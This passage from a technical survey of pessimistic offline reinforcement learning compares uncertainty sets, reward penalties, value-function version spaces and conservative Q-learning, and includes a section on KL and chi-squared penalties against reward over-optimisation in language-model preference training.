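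Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, use this set in a method called Constrained Pessimistic Policy Optimization, or CPPO. It picks the policy with the highest minimum value over 𝒫. For a finite class of |ℳ| models and a dataset of n records in total, they set ζ = c₁ ln(c₂|ℳ|/δ)/n. If the true model is in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

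J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ c₃ (1 − γ)⁻² √[C†(π′) ln(c₂|ℳ|/δ) / n]

for every comparator π′, including policies that depend on the whole history. Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. A larger class costs little because its size enters through a logarithm. Going from a thousand candidates to a million at δ = 0.05 requires about 70% more records, if c₂ is 1.

The guarantee needs only partial coverage, also called single-policy coverage. The coefficient C†(π′) measures this coverage as the largest ratio, over all candidate models in the class, of a model's mean squared error along the comparator's path to its mean squared error on the data. C† is never greater than the concentrability coefficient C and can be much smaller. For example, if the candidates differ only in how sensitive patients are to vasopressin, a candidate that is wrong in an unrecorded state will also be wrong in the recorded ones, where its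 error can be detected. C† can then be finite even though C is infinite.

This advantage disappears when ℳ contains every possible transition table. C† then equals C, and the logarithm of the number of candidates is replaced by a term of order S²A, roughly the number of probabilities the learner must estimate. CPPO therefore has the same S² dependence as the L1 balls.

The guarantee fails if the true model is outside ℳ. Suppose every candidate gives all patients the same sensitivity, but real patients differ. More records would then shrink the set around the best of the wrong models, and the bound could be too high. Uehara and Sun also leave the constants unspecified, so a practitioner has to choose the slack without knowing exactly what confidence it provides.

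Computation is another obstacle. One parameter may affect many states, so a likelihood set is generally not rectangular, and finding the lowest policy value over the set can be NP-hard. Uehara and Sun propose repeatedly sampling a model from a Bayesian posterior and improving the policy slightly under each one. This avoids the minimisation, but its guarantee holds only on average over the prior, not in the worst case.

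### Training the model as an adversary

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, use gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, to search for a bad but believable model. The set they aim to search is closely related to the likelihood set and also comes from Uehara and Sun. It contains the models whose squared total variation distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the dataset, is at most ξ. Total variation distance is half the L1 distance. Because ξ limits only the average, a model in the set can differ greatly from the best-fitting model on state-action pairs that are rare in the data. Moving half the probability for a pair that makes up 1% of the data adds only 0.0025 to the average, and changing the model where there are no data adds nothing.

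RAMBO first fits its networks to the records in the usual way. It then alternates between two steps. In the first, the policy improves using real records and short simulated sequences, of two or five moves, that the model generates from recorded states. In the second, the model's parameters change so as to reduce

λ · (value of the current policy under the model) − (average ln probability of the recorded outcomes).

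The first term trains the model to make the policy perform badly, and the second trains it to fit the data. The weight λ on the first term is small, at most 0.0003 in the experiments, so the second term dominates where there are records. Elsewhere nothing directly opposes the first term, and the model predicts steadily worse outcomes for the policy as training continues.

To lower the policy's value, the update compares each simulated outcome with the average for that state and action. In the three-state backup, the update makes moving to the state worth 0 more probable because that outcome is 7.5 below average, and makes moving to the state worth 10 less probable because that outcome is 2.5 above average. Common methods for improving a policy use the same procedure, but they adjust the probabilities of actions instead of next states, and they do so to raise the policy's value.

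Rigter and colleagues quote Uehara and Sun's guarantee, but it applies to an exact solution of the original max-min problem. RAMBO replaces total variation with likelihood. It also replaces the limit ξ with a fixed weight λ, so nothing keeps the model inside the set. If the model leaves the set in a direction that lowers the policy's value, the estimate only becomes more pessimistic. The more serious risk is that gradient descent stops before it finds the worst model. The computed value is then higher than the true minimum and may also be higher than the policy's real value. The value estimates come from another neural network, which adds its own errors. The user also has to choose λ. Rigter and colleagues got their best results on some datasets with λ set to 0, which removes the adversary.

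### Ensembles of neural networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Each network takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next state and reward. The uncertainty set for a pair is simply the list of predictions:

𝒫(s, a) = {p₁(· | s, a), …, p_N(· | s, a)}.

This method suits states made up of many continuous measurements, where counting does not work. The networks tend to agree where records are plentiful, because they have all fitted much the same data, but they extrapolate differently where records are scarce, so the set of models widens there. Other methods use this disagreement to calculate a penalty.

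No theorem guarantees that the set contains the true model or that the lowest prediction is a lower bound. If five networks predict average next-state values of 7.2, 7.4, 7.5, 7.7 and 7.9, the estimated worst case is 7.2, even if the true value is 4. Networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes the prediction look more certain than it is.

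Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, build the minimum over an ensemble into each backup:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over i of E[V(s′)], with s′ drawn from pᵢ.

The worst network can differ between state-action pairs, as in any sa-rectangular set, so the resulting value may be lower than the value under any single network.

"Regularized" in the name refers to a limit on how fast the policy changes. Each new policy multiplies the old probability of an action by exp(Q(s, a)/α) and rescales the products to add up to 1. If the old policy was equally likely to choose either of two actions with values of 5 and 4, and α is 1, the new one chooses the better action 73% of the time. A larger α makes the change smaller.

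Lin and colleagues prove that these updates never reduce the worst-case value over a given set of models. Each update solves a max-min problem that penalizes a policy for differing from the old one. The old policy incurs no penalty, so its score is its worst-case value. The new policy maximizes the score, so it scores at least as high, and removing the penalty cannot lower its value. The proof assumes exact solutions, but the practical algorithm approximates them with neural networks. More importantly, the proof concerns only the worst case over the set the user supplies. If that set does not include the true model, improvement in the worst case implies nothing about the policy's real value.

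The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Lin and colleagues tested it on 18 datasets from the standard D4RL benchmark, recorded from three simulated robots. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, it averaged 89.1. The next best method, by Guo and colleagues, averaged 88.2 and does not always use the lowest value among its sampled models. The new method scored higher on 11 datasets and lower on 7. Its entire lead in the average comes from one dataset for a walking robot, where it scored 96.4 against 79.9. Each of its scores is also an average of only four training runs. These results do not show a clear advantage for using the strict worst case.

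A second experiment tested the minimisation by using a randomly chosen network instead of the worst one. Scores fell on all 18 datasets, typically by about 10%. The largest fall was 72%, for a hopping robot with data from random actions. Results also varied more between runs on every dataset, with a standard deviation up to 34 times as large. Taking the worst member therefore helped this algorithm, even though there is no stated probability that the algorithm's values are lower bounds.

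## Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A learner can keep its single best estimate of the transition model and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever that estimate may be wrong, instead of searching a set of models for the worst one. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve. Choosing the size of the penalty is difficult because small errors in the model add up over the steps of a task.

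### How one-step errors add up

Let P̂ be the learned model and P the true one. Let W(t) be the expected total reward of a policy π that runs for t steps in the learned model and then continues in the real environment. Then W(0) is the true value J(π, P), and W(t) approaches the estimated value J(π, P̂) as t grows.

W(t) and W(t + 1) differ in only one transition. The first t moves are the same, the next state comes from P in one case and from P̂ in the other, and everything afterwards is real. If V is the policy's true value function, the effect of that one transition is

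G(s, a) = E[V(s′) under P̂] − E[V(s′) under P],

averaged over the pairs that the policy reaches after t steps in the learned model and discounted by γᵗ⁺¹. Adding up the differences for all t cancels every W except the first and the last:

J(π, P̂) − J(π, P) = γ/(1 − γ) × average of G(s, a),

where the average uses the policy's occupancy in the learned model. Theorists call this the simulation lemma or the telescoping lemma. The learner can generate the path, since it has the learned model, but it cannot compute G, which depends on the unknown P and V.

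In the earlier three-state backup, the next states are worth 0, 5 and 10. Suppose the learned model gives the best state 0.01 too much probability and the worst state 0.01 too little. The L1 error is 0.02, and G is 0.1. If every step has an error like this and γ is 0.9, the learned model overestimates the policy's value by 9 × 0.1 = 0.9.

With rewards between 0 and 1, an average L1 error of 0.02 cannot do more damage than this. Values then lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so G is at most half the L1 error times 1/(1 − γ), and a safe correction is

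γ/(1 − γ)² × half the average L1 error.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Correction for an L1 error of 0.02 | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 99% |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is useless. A policy that looks nearly perfect in the learned model gets a lower bound of about zero, but its value could not be below zero anyway because rewards cannot be negative.

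The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter, enters the correction twice. A longer task has more steps at which the model can be wrong, and each error can affect more of the steps that follow. Relative to the scale of values, the correction is 11 times as large at a discount of 0.99 as at 0.9. Since L1 margins shrink with the square root of the number of records, keeping the same relative precision takes 121 times as many records. For hourly decisions, a discount of 0.99 means looking about four days ahead, which is not an unusual length of stay in intensive care.

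The correction assumes that any misplaced probability moves between the best and worst possible futures. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) also give a version for values that change smoothly from state to state. Suppose a model's blood pressure predictions are off by 2 mmHg and each 1 mmHg changes a patient's value by at most 0.01. Then G is at most 0.02, and the correction at a discount of 0.99 is about 2 on the scale of 100. However, Yu and colleagues say this smoothness assumption generally cannot be verified, and they prefer the cruder bound.

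### Charging for uncertainty in the reward

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, spreads the correction over individual decisions. Let u(s, a) be an upper limit on half the L1 error at each pair. The learner replaces the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γ/(1 − γ),

and looks for the best policy in the learned model with this reward. By the simulation lemma, the total penalised reward of any policy is a lower bound on its true value.

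The guarantee follows from the inequality behind pessimism: the learned policy's shortfall is at most the gap between the comparator's true value and its lower bound. The learned model's estimate of the comparator's value may be too low by as much as the total penalty along the comparator's path, and the learner then subtracts that penalty as well, so the shortfall is at most twice the total penalty. With γ = 0.9 and an average L1 error of 0.02 along the comparator's path, the bound is 1.8 on the scale of 10.

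In practice nobody has a valid u for a neural network. Yu and colleagues train an ensemble of networks, and their penalty is the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. They concede that this has no theoretical guarantee, so the user has to tune λ. The predicted standard deviation also differs from model error. It can be large for a well-recorded treatment whose results vary between patients, and small where every network's prediction is wrong.

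The heuristic let policies benefit from going beyond the data. In one test, the records came from a simulated cheetah that was learning to run, and the new reward favoured jumping. MOPO earned about 4,020, while the best recorded episode earned 1,810 and the same algorithm without a penalty earned 2,970. MOPO did much worse on some narrow datasets. On a hopping-robot dataset that was half expert play, it scored 24 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while plain imitation scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

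A penalty can also keep the learner from trying a good region in simulation. In *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024) built a task on a square where the data covered only a diagonal strip and the high rewards lay beyond it. A policy trained with MOPO never reached them. Zhai and colleagues then generated simulated experience with a second policy, which earned a bonus for uncertainty. A policy trained on that experience with the usual penalised rewards did reach the high rewards. Since the penalty was the same, at least part of MOPO's failure must have come from exploring the model too little.

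### Ending the episode in unknown regions

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that half the model's L1 error there is at most some threshold α. Every other pair is unknown, even if the model happens to be right about it. For known pairs, the learner uses the estimated model unchanged. From an unknown pair, the simulated episode moves to an extra state called HALT and stays there, collecting the lowest possible reward at every step.

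The resulting value is only approximately a lower bound, because the learner subtracts nothing for errors of up to α in the known region. If rewards lie between −R and R, the pessimistic value can exceed the true one by up to 2γRα/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in the starting states. With R = 1, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 198, when values can only range from −100 to 100. MOReL therefore has the same problem with long horizons as MOPO.

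The learned policy can also lose more to a comparator that enters the unknown region sooner. If the comparator first enters it after T steps, the loss includes a term of up to 2Rγᵀ/(1 − γ). In the same example, this is about 73 for T = 100 but only 1.3 for T = 500. More records help by reducing α and moving pairs from unknown to known.

*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual practical detector, which marks a state-action pair as unknown if any two predictions from an ensemble differ by more than a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over this rule because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the detector and the penalty as components that a single algorithm can combine.

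The reward in HALT has to suit the task. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the episode with a reward of zero, which is pessimistic when rewards are never negative. But if a task gives a reward of −1 per step until it is finished, a policy would gain by entering unknown states as soon as possible.

### Pessimistic value iteration

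MOPO and MOReL guard against errors in the whole distribution of next states, although all that matters for a decision is the average value of those states. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, put the penalty on that average directly. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps H and rewards between 0 and 1. It works backwards from the end, where the remaining value V̂ is zero. At each step h, from H down to 1, it does the following:

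1. It estimates from the records, for every state and action, the average of r + V̂(s′), where V̂ is the value function that it has just computed for step h + 1.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a).
3. It raises negative results to 0 and cuts results above H − h + 1, the most that anyone could still earn. The result is Q̂(s, a).
4. It picks the action with the highest Q̂ in each state, and that Q̂ becomes the state's V̂.

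The penalty Γ(s, a) must be a valid margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate in the first step must be within Γ(s, a) of the true average for all states, actions and steps at once.

When the margins hold, induction shows that every V̂ is a lower bound on what the learned policy will really earn. After the last step both are zero. Now suppose that V̂ is a valid lower bound from step h + 1 onwards. Then at step h

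estimate − Γ ≤ true average of r + V̂(s′) ≤ true average of r + V(s′),

where V is the learned policy's true value from step h + 1. The first inequality holds because the estimate is at most Γ too high, and the second because V̂ ≤ V. The right-hand side is the true value of taking the action and then following the learned policy. Raising a negative result to zero does no harm because the true value cannot be negative. So the bound also holds at step h, and the argument continues back to the first step. (Jin and colleagues state the result for the best policy's value, but the same steps cover the learned policy's own.)

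To see how much this caution costs, let ι(s, a) be the true average of r + V̂(s′) minus Q̂(s, a). It lies between 0 and 2Γ, since the estimate may be Γ too low before the learner subtracts another Γ. Jin and colleagues show that, because the learned policy always takes the action with the highest Q̂,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ (sum of ι along the comparator's path) − (sum of ι along the learned policy's path).

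The second sum is never negative, so it can be dropped, and the loss is at most twice the total penalty along the comparator's path. If a task has 10 steps and each of the comparator's decisions carries a penalty of 0.05, the learned policy loses at most 1 out of 10. Without a penalty, ι can be negative, and it tends to be most negative where the learned policy goes, because the learner picked those actions for their high estimates. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between the policy and the errors.

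### The penalty for linear models

The proof does not specify Γ. Jin and colleagues derive it for linear Markov decision processes, in which the average reward and the next-state probabilities are linear functions of d known features, φ(s, a). Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that a table with one feature for each state-action pair is a special case.

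The learner estimates the average of r + V̂(s′) by linear regression on the features. The penalty is

Γ(s, a) = b √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)), with Λ = I + sum of φφᵀ over the records for that step.

The matrix Λ measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space. Suppose there are two features and the records contain 99 decisions with φ = (1, 0) and 3 with φ = (0, 1). The diagonal entries of Λ are then 100 and 4, which gives penalties of 0.1b and 0.5b. A decision with φ = (0.6, 0.8) never appears in the records, but its penalty is only about 0.4b because the records cover both features. In the special case of a table, records of one pair don't reduce the penalty for another, and a pair with N records has a penalty of b/√(N + 1).

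The factor b is of order dH, ignoring logarithms, and the learner adds up H penalties, so the bound again contains two factors of H. Jin and colleagues also prove that on some problems no algorithm can lose less than a constant times the sum of the square-root terms along the best policy's path. Pessimistic value iteration is therefore within a factor of about b of the best possible worst-case guarantee. With 10 features and 10 steps, that factor could still be in the hundreds.

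### When a penalty is a worst case

Subtracting some penalties gives exactly the same value as taking a minimum over an uncertainty set. In the three-state backup, minimizing over an L1 ball of radius 0.4 lowered the average from 7.5 to 5.5. Subtracting half the radius times the difference in value between the best and worst next states, 0.2 × 10 = 2, gives the same result. The two methods agree as long as the best next state's probability is at least half the radius.

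MOPO's penalty does not depend on the values of the next states, so it lowers the estimated value even when those states are all worth the same. Changing the transition probabilities cannot have that effect. The penalty is equivalent to a worst case over rewards, in which the transitions stay as estimated and an adversary may lower each reward by up to λu(s, a).

| Method | What it subtracts or changes | Equivalent worst case |
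|---|---|---|
| L1 ball | Half the radius × spread of next-state values | Any transition probabilities within the radius |
| MOPO | λu(s, a) | Estimated transitions, rewards up to λu(s, a) lower |
| MOReL | Moves unknown pairs to HALT | Estimated transitions for known pairs, any at all (including HALT) for unknown ones |
| Linear pessimistic value iteration | b √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) | Any regression weights in an ellipsoid around the estimate |

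For the linear penalty, the ellipsoid contains all weights w with (w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ) ≤ b², where ŵ is the estimate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest prediction φᵀw in this region is φᵀŵ − b √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The region also has a Bayesian interpretation, since Jin and colleagues show that with a suitable prior, the posterior distribution of the weights is normal with mean ŵ and covariance Λ⁻¹. Some weights in the ellipsoid may not correspond to any possible transition model, so the penalty can be larger than it would be if the minimum were taken only over possible models.

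MOPO's deduction is also never smaller than the L1 ball's if both use the same error limits, because it uses the largest possible spread of values instead of the actual one. MOPO is faster, though, since the learner does not have to solve a minimisation at every backup.

### Penalising departures from the behaviour policy

A cruder approach, behaviour regularisation, needs no estimate of uncertainty. The learner subtracts a measure of how far its policy departs from the behaviour policy, because there is most data on what the demonstrator did most often. One family of algorithms, BRAC, subtracts this measure from the value estimates, while BEAR restricts the policy to actions that the demonstrator might plausibly have taken. The weakness is that a policy can differ from the demonstrator's even when the data leave little doubt about its value. If a hospital has given two drugs equally often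 to 10,000 patients, the records show clearly which works better, but a policy that always gives the better drug still incurs the penalty.

The commonest measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(a | s)/π_b(a | s)) over the policy's own actions, where π_b is the behaviour policy. In a one-step problem with estimated rewards r̂, a policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence chooses each action with probability proportional to

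π_b(a | s) exp(r̂(s, a)/β).

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the policy can therefore make an action up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it was in the data. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000.

At present, this matters most for language models. Developers collect people's preferences between pairs of responses, estimate a reward from them, and train the model to increase it, usually with a KL penalty for departing from the model that generated the responses. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. As training goes on, the estimated reward may keep rising while the responses get worse. This over-optimisation is the same overestimation that affects any learner with a fixed dataset.

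Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences between pairs of responses in the data. For responses drawn from another policy π, the average error in these differences can be as large as ε√C₁(π), where C₁(π), an averaged version of the concentrability coefficient, is the average of π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) over the actions π takes. The possible error therefore grows with the square root of this ratio, while the KL penalty grows only with its logarithm.

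They replace it with a penalty of βC₁(π), which is the chi-squared divergence apart from a constant and a factor of 2. For any β,

ε√C₁(π) ≤ βC₁(π) + ε²/(4β).

The penalty thus covers the whole error except for ε²/(4β), which is the same for every policy and so does not affect their ranking. Up to this constant, the penalised reward is therefore a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the behaviour policy. The chi-squared penalty also keeps any action from becoming more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as in the data. In the example above, this limit is 11 instead of 22,000.

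An example with four responses shows how the KL and chi-squared penalties differ. The behaviour policy gives response A half the time, B and C 0.5% of the time each, and D otherwise. A is worth 0.5 and D is worth 0. One of B and C is worth 1 and the other 0, and only the data can show which. About 13% of datasets with 100 comparisons contain neither B nor C, and the learner may then guess wrongly. If it does, a KL-regularised learner with β = 0.1 gives the wrongly chosen response about 60% of the time and loses 0.30 compared with always giving A. With a chi-squared penalty of the same strength (plus a KL term, as in the method below), the learner gives that response 3% of the time and loses 0.03. With the best β for each, the losses are 0.08 with the KL penalty and 0.02 with the chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which the KL penalty fails for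 every β.

The practical algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β ln z as the reward, where z is the ratio of new to old probability, and χPO uses β(z + ln z) instead. It keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to zero, where the derivation breaks down. With a well-chosen β, the loss against any comparator π′ is of order √(C₁(π′)/n) for n comparisons, so the only coverage that matters is coverage of that comparator. The constant factor in this bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on C₁(π′), which is unknown.

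Huang and colleagues tested both methods on a one-billion-parameter model that summarised online posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the two are indistinguishable. χPO has an advantage when training runs too long or the penalty is too small, so in this test it does more to protect against bad tuning than to improve the model. The theory also requires preferences to come from an underlying reward. If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, Huang and colleagues prove that covering a single good policy is no longer enough.

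Later work has refined the comparison between the two penalties. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) includes the penalty in the goal, so a policy's score is its reward minus its departure from the behaviour policy. For the KL divergence, an algorithm with added pessimism then needs a number of records proportional to 1/ε, where ε is now the tolerated shortfall in this score, instead of the usual 1/ε². The number still grows with the coverage coefficient of the best policy, which the paper proves is unavoidable. For divergences that curve more strongly, such as chi-squared, the same rate holds without added pessimism or any coverage condition. This result is weaker than it sounds because a policy that strays far from the data scores badly by definition, whatever its true reward. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits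 with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate, again with pessimism, for the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises a policy for abandoning responses that the behaviour policy gives.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) offers a different explanation. Its hypothesis is that offline methods over-optimise more than online ones because they compute the penalty only on old responses, which provide little information about a policy that has since moved away from them. The proposed remedy is to reweight the old responses towards those the current policy would give. This is compatible with changing the form of the penalty, and neither paper's evidence rules out the other's explanation.

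Pessimism can also be applied after training, when the model answers a prompt. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and returns the one with the highest estimated reward, so a larger N gives it more chances to pick a response whose reward is overestimated. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this procedure can be suboptimal and gives a pessimistic alternative that is optimal within the paper's framework.

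## Taking the worst case over value functions

A learner can choose between actions without a transition model, which would have to predict every measurement in a patient's next state. It needs only each action's value, which is a single number. It can therefore keep a set of value functions that fit the records and take the lowest value that any of them gives a policy as that policy's pessimistic value. This method also avoids pointwise penalties, which need a valid margin of error for every state-action pair.

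### Measuring how well a value function fits

Take a policy π and a candidate value function f, which gives a number f(s, a) for every state and action. Write f(s, π) for the average of f(s, a) over the actions that π takes in state s. The Bellman error of f is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation:

f(s, a) − E[r + γf(s′, π)].

The policy's true value function, Q^π, is the only function whose Bellman error is zero everywhere. For any other function, if every episode starts in state s₀,

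f(s₀, π) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × average Bellman error of f along the policy's path.

The later terms cancel, as in the simulation lemma, so f(s, a) − γf(s′, π) averages to (1 − γ)f(s₀, π) along the path. The average reward is (1 − γ)J(π). If the Bellman error on the path is small, then f(s₀, π) is a good estimate of the policy's value, J(π).

Measuring the error from records is hard because each record shows one next state instead of the average over next states. Suppose an action earns nothing immediately and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the action is worth 4.5. Single records give targets of 0 and 9, so the mean squared error is 20.25 even though the value is right. A function that also values the action at 4.5 but wrongly rates both next states at 5 would have no error on these records. Choosing by raw squared error therefore favours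 functions that make the future look more predictable than it is. Jiang and Xie call this the double-sampling problem, because a simulator could solve it by drawing two independent next states for each action.

With a fixed dataset, the learner can instead estimate the part of the error that is due to chance and subtract it. It holds the targets fixed and finds the function g that predicts them best, among all functions in its class ℱ. It then computes

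Ê(f, π) = mean squared error of f − mean squared error of the best g.

In the example, the best prediction of 0 and 9 is 4.5, so the difference is zero for the correct function. If a function rates the next states correctly but gives the action a value of 6, the difference is 22.5 − 20.25 = 2.25, which is the square of its Bellman error of 1.5.

### The version space and its minimum

The version space of a policy contains every candidate with a small estimated error:

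ℱ(π) = {f in ℱ : Ê(f, π) ≤ ε}.

It resembles the version space of models, except that the learner needs a separate one for each policy because the Bellman error depends on the policy. The pessimistic value is

L(π) = min over f in ℱ(π) of f(s₀, π).

If ε is large enough, Q^π passes the test for every policy at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The minimum is then at most Q^π(s₀, π), which equals J(π), so L(π) is a valid lower bound. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) choose the policy with the highest L(π) in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

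The proof assumes that ℱ contains the true value function of every policy under consideration (realizability). It also assumes that putting any function from ℱ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation produces another function in ℱ (Bellman completeness).

Without realizability, Q^π may be missing from the version space, and the bound can be too high. If only completeness fails, the bound stays valid but can be too low. In the example above, suppose no function in ℱ assigns the action 4.5 and the closest assigns it 6. The learner would subtract 22.5 instead of 20.25, and the function that assigns 6 would seem to have no error. Bad candidates would stay in the version space, and some might give the policy a very low value. Jiang and Xie point out that completeness is therefore necessary only for the comparator, whose lower bound has to be close to its true value.

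Completeness is an awkward assumption because enlarging ℱ can break it. Each added function has its own right-hand side in the Bellman equation, which ℱ must also contain. In ordinary prediction problems, by contrast, enlarging the class cannot move the best candidate further from the truth.

### What the guarantee says

By the inequality behind pessimism, the learned policy falls short of a comparator π′ by at most J(π′) − L(π′). The formula for f(s₀, π) − J(π) limits this gap, since every function in the version space has a small error on the data and the concentrability coefficient C converts that into a small error along the comparator's path. With V = 1/(1 − γ) as the highest possible value, the shortfall is of order

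V/(1 − γ) × √[C(π′) ln(|ℱ||Π|/δ) / n],

where |ℱ| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate functions and policies. The learner never has to know C, which it could not compute anyway because C depends on the unknown transitions.

The constants are large, however. Xie and colleagues set the threshold ε = 139V² ln(|ℱ||Π|/δ)/n when ℱ contains the true value functions exactly. With γ = 0.9, a thousand functions, a thousand policies, δ = 0.05 and a million records, ε is about 0.23. A mean squared error of 0.23 could make the bound 4.8 too low on a scale of 10, even if the data matched the comparator's path perfectly. A smaller ε would give a more useful bound, but the stated confidence would no longer hold. If ℱ only approximates the true value functions, ε also has to grow by an amount that depends on the approximation error, which the learner would have to know.

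Taking the worst case over value functions can give a smaller penalty than pointwise methods do, because one function has to fit all the records and its errors can cancel. In the earlier linear model with two features, the data gave penalties of 0.1b in the first direction and 0.5b in the second. Suppose the comparator makes decisions with features (1, 1) half the time and (1, −1) otherwise. A pointwise method subtracts about 0.51b for each. But if a candidate's Bellman error is linear in the features, any error in the second weight raises one decision's value as much as it lowers the other's, so only the average feature vector, (1, 0), matters, and its penalty would be 0.1b.

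The guarantee also applies to comparators that make decisions not recorded in the data. Xie and colleagues divide such a comparator's path into a covered part and a remainder. The loss from the remainder depends on how much the surviving functions disagree there, so it can be small even if the comparator often makes unrecorded decisions. The proof allows any division, so the guarantee holds for the best one without the learner having to choose it.

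### An iterative algorithm

Computing L(π) for every policy is impossible when there are millions of them. Xie and colleagues therefore propose pessimistic soft policy iteration, or PSPI. It starts with a policy π₁ that takes every action equally often, and repeats two steps for T rounds:

1. It finds the function fₜ in ℱ with the lowest f(s₀, πₜ) + λÊ(f, πₜ). The first term favours functions that give the current policy a low value, and the second favours functions that fit the data.
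2. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηfₜ(s, a)) and rescales, which gives the next policy.

The final policy picks one of the T policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

The second step, mirror descent, is the same gradual update that Lin and colleagues use with an ensemble of models. The steps have to be small because the worst function changes with the policy. In the earlier example, only one of two drugs works. With a single attack to treat, a policy that always switched to the higher-rated drug would alternate between them forever, and the worst function would give it a value of 0 in every round. With η = 0.1, the policy only moves from giving each drug half the time to giving one of them 52.5% of the time, and then back, so its worst-case value never falls below 0.475.

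The proof splits the shortfall in round t into three parts:

J(π′) − J(πₜ) = (A + B)/(1 − γ) + [fₜ(s₀, πₜ) − J(πₜ)].

A is the average of fₜ(s, π′) − fₜ(s, πₜ) along the comparator's path, and B is minus the average Bellman error of fₜ along that path. Because fₜ scores no worse in the first step than the true value function does, the last bracket is at most λ times the true value function's estimated error, which is small. B is small if the data cover the comparator, since fₜ fits the data. Mirror descent makes the average of A over the rounds shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

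PSPI is faster than the exact method but has a weaker guarantee. Its shortfall shrinks as n^(−1/5), or as n^(−1/3) for linear value functions, while that of the exact method shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving the shortfall therefore takes 32, 8 and 4 times as many records respectively. The general rate is slow because more rounds produce a larger class of possible policies, and the bounds have to hold for all of them. Completeness must also hold for every policy the algorithm might produce along the way. For linear value functions, the first step has a quadratic objective that can be minimised efficiently. Bellman-consistent pessimism is still used, for example in *OPRIDE* (2026), as the basis of a method that learns from preferences.

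Neural networks make the first step much harder, because Ê itself contains a search for the best g. Jiang and Xie report that such nested searches are difficult to tune. The neural-network version of PSPI by Ching-An Cheng and coauthors, which trains a policy relative to a reference policy, uses ordinary backups instead, which breaks the guarantee. In a task with a fixed number of steps, backups start at the last step and fix later values before earlier ones. Pessimism about the starting state can then no longer change the later values, so the result may not be the lowest starting value that fits the data.

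Storing every earlier value function is also a burden, so practical methods usually train a separate policy network instead. This network cannot adjust its actions independently in each state, so improving them in one state can make them worse in another. The learner can balance these effects well on average over the recorded states, but the comparator may visit those states in different proportions. Jiang and Xie describe handling separate policy classes efficiently as an open problem.

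### Pushing down the values of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, lowers values directly instead of searching for the worst function. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the value function to minimise

α × (average Q over the new policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions) + ½ × mean squared error of the usual backup.

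Both averages use recorded states. The first pushes down the values of actions that the new policy favours, and the second pushes up the values of actions that the demonstrator took. If Q is a table, the minimum is the usual backup minus

α(π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) − 1).

Suppose the demonstrator gave drug A 90% of the time and drug B 10% of the time, the new policy reverses these proportions, and α is 0.1. The table shows how a single backup changes each value, with and without the term that pushes values up.

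| Drug | Demonstrator | New policy | Change, push down only | Change, CQL |
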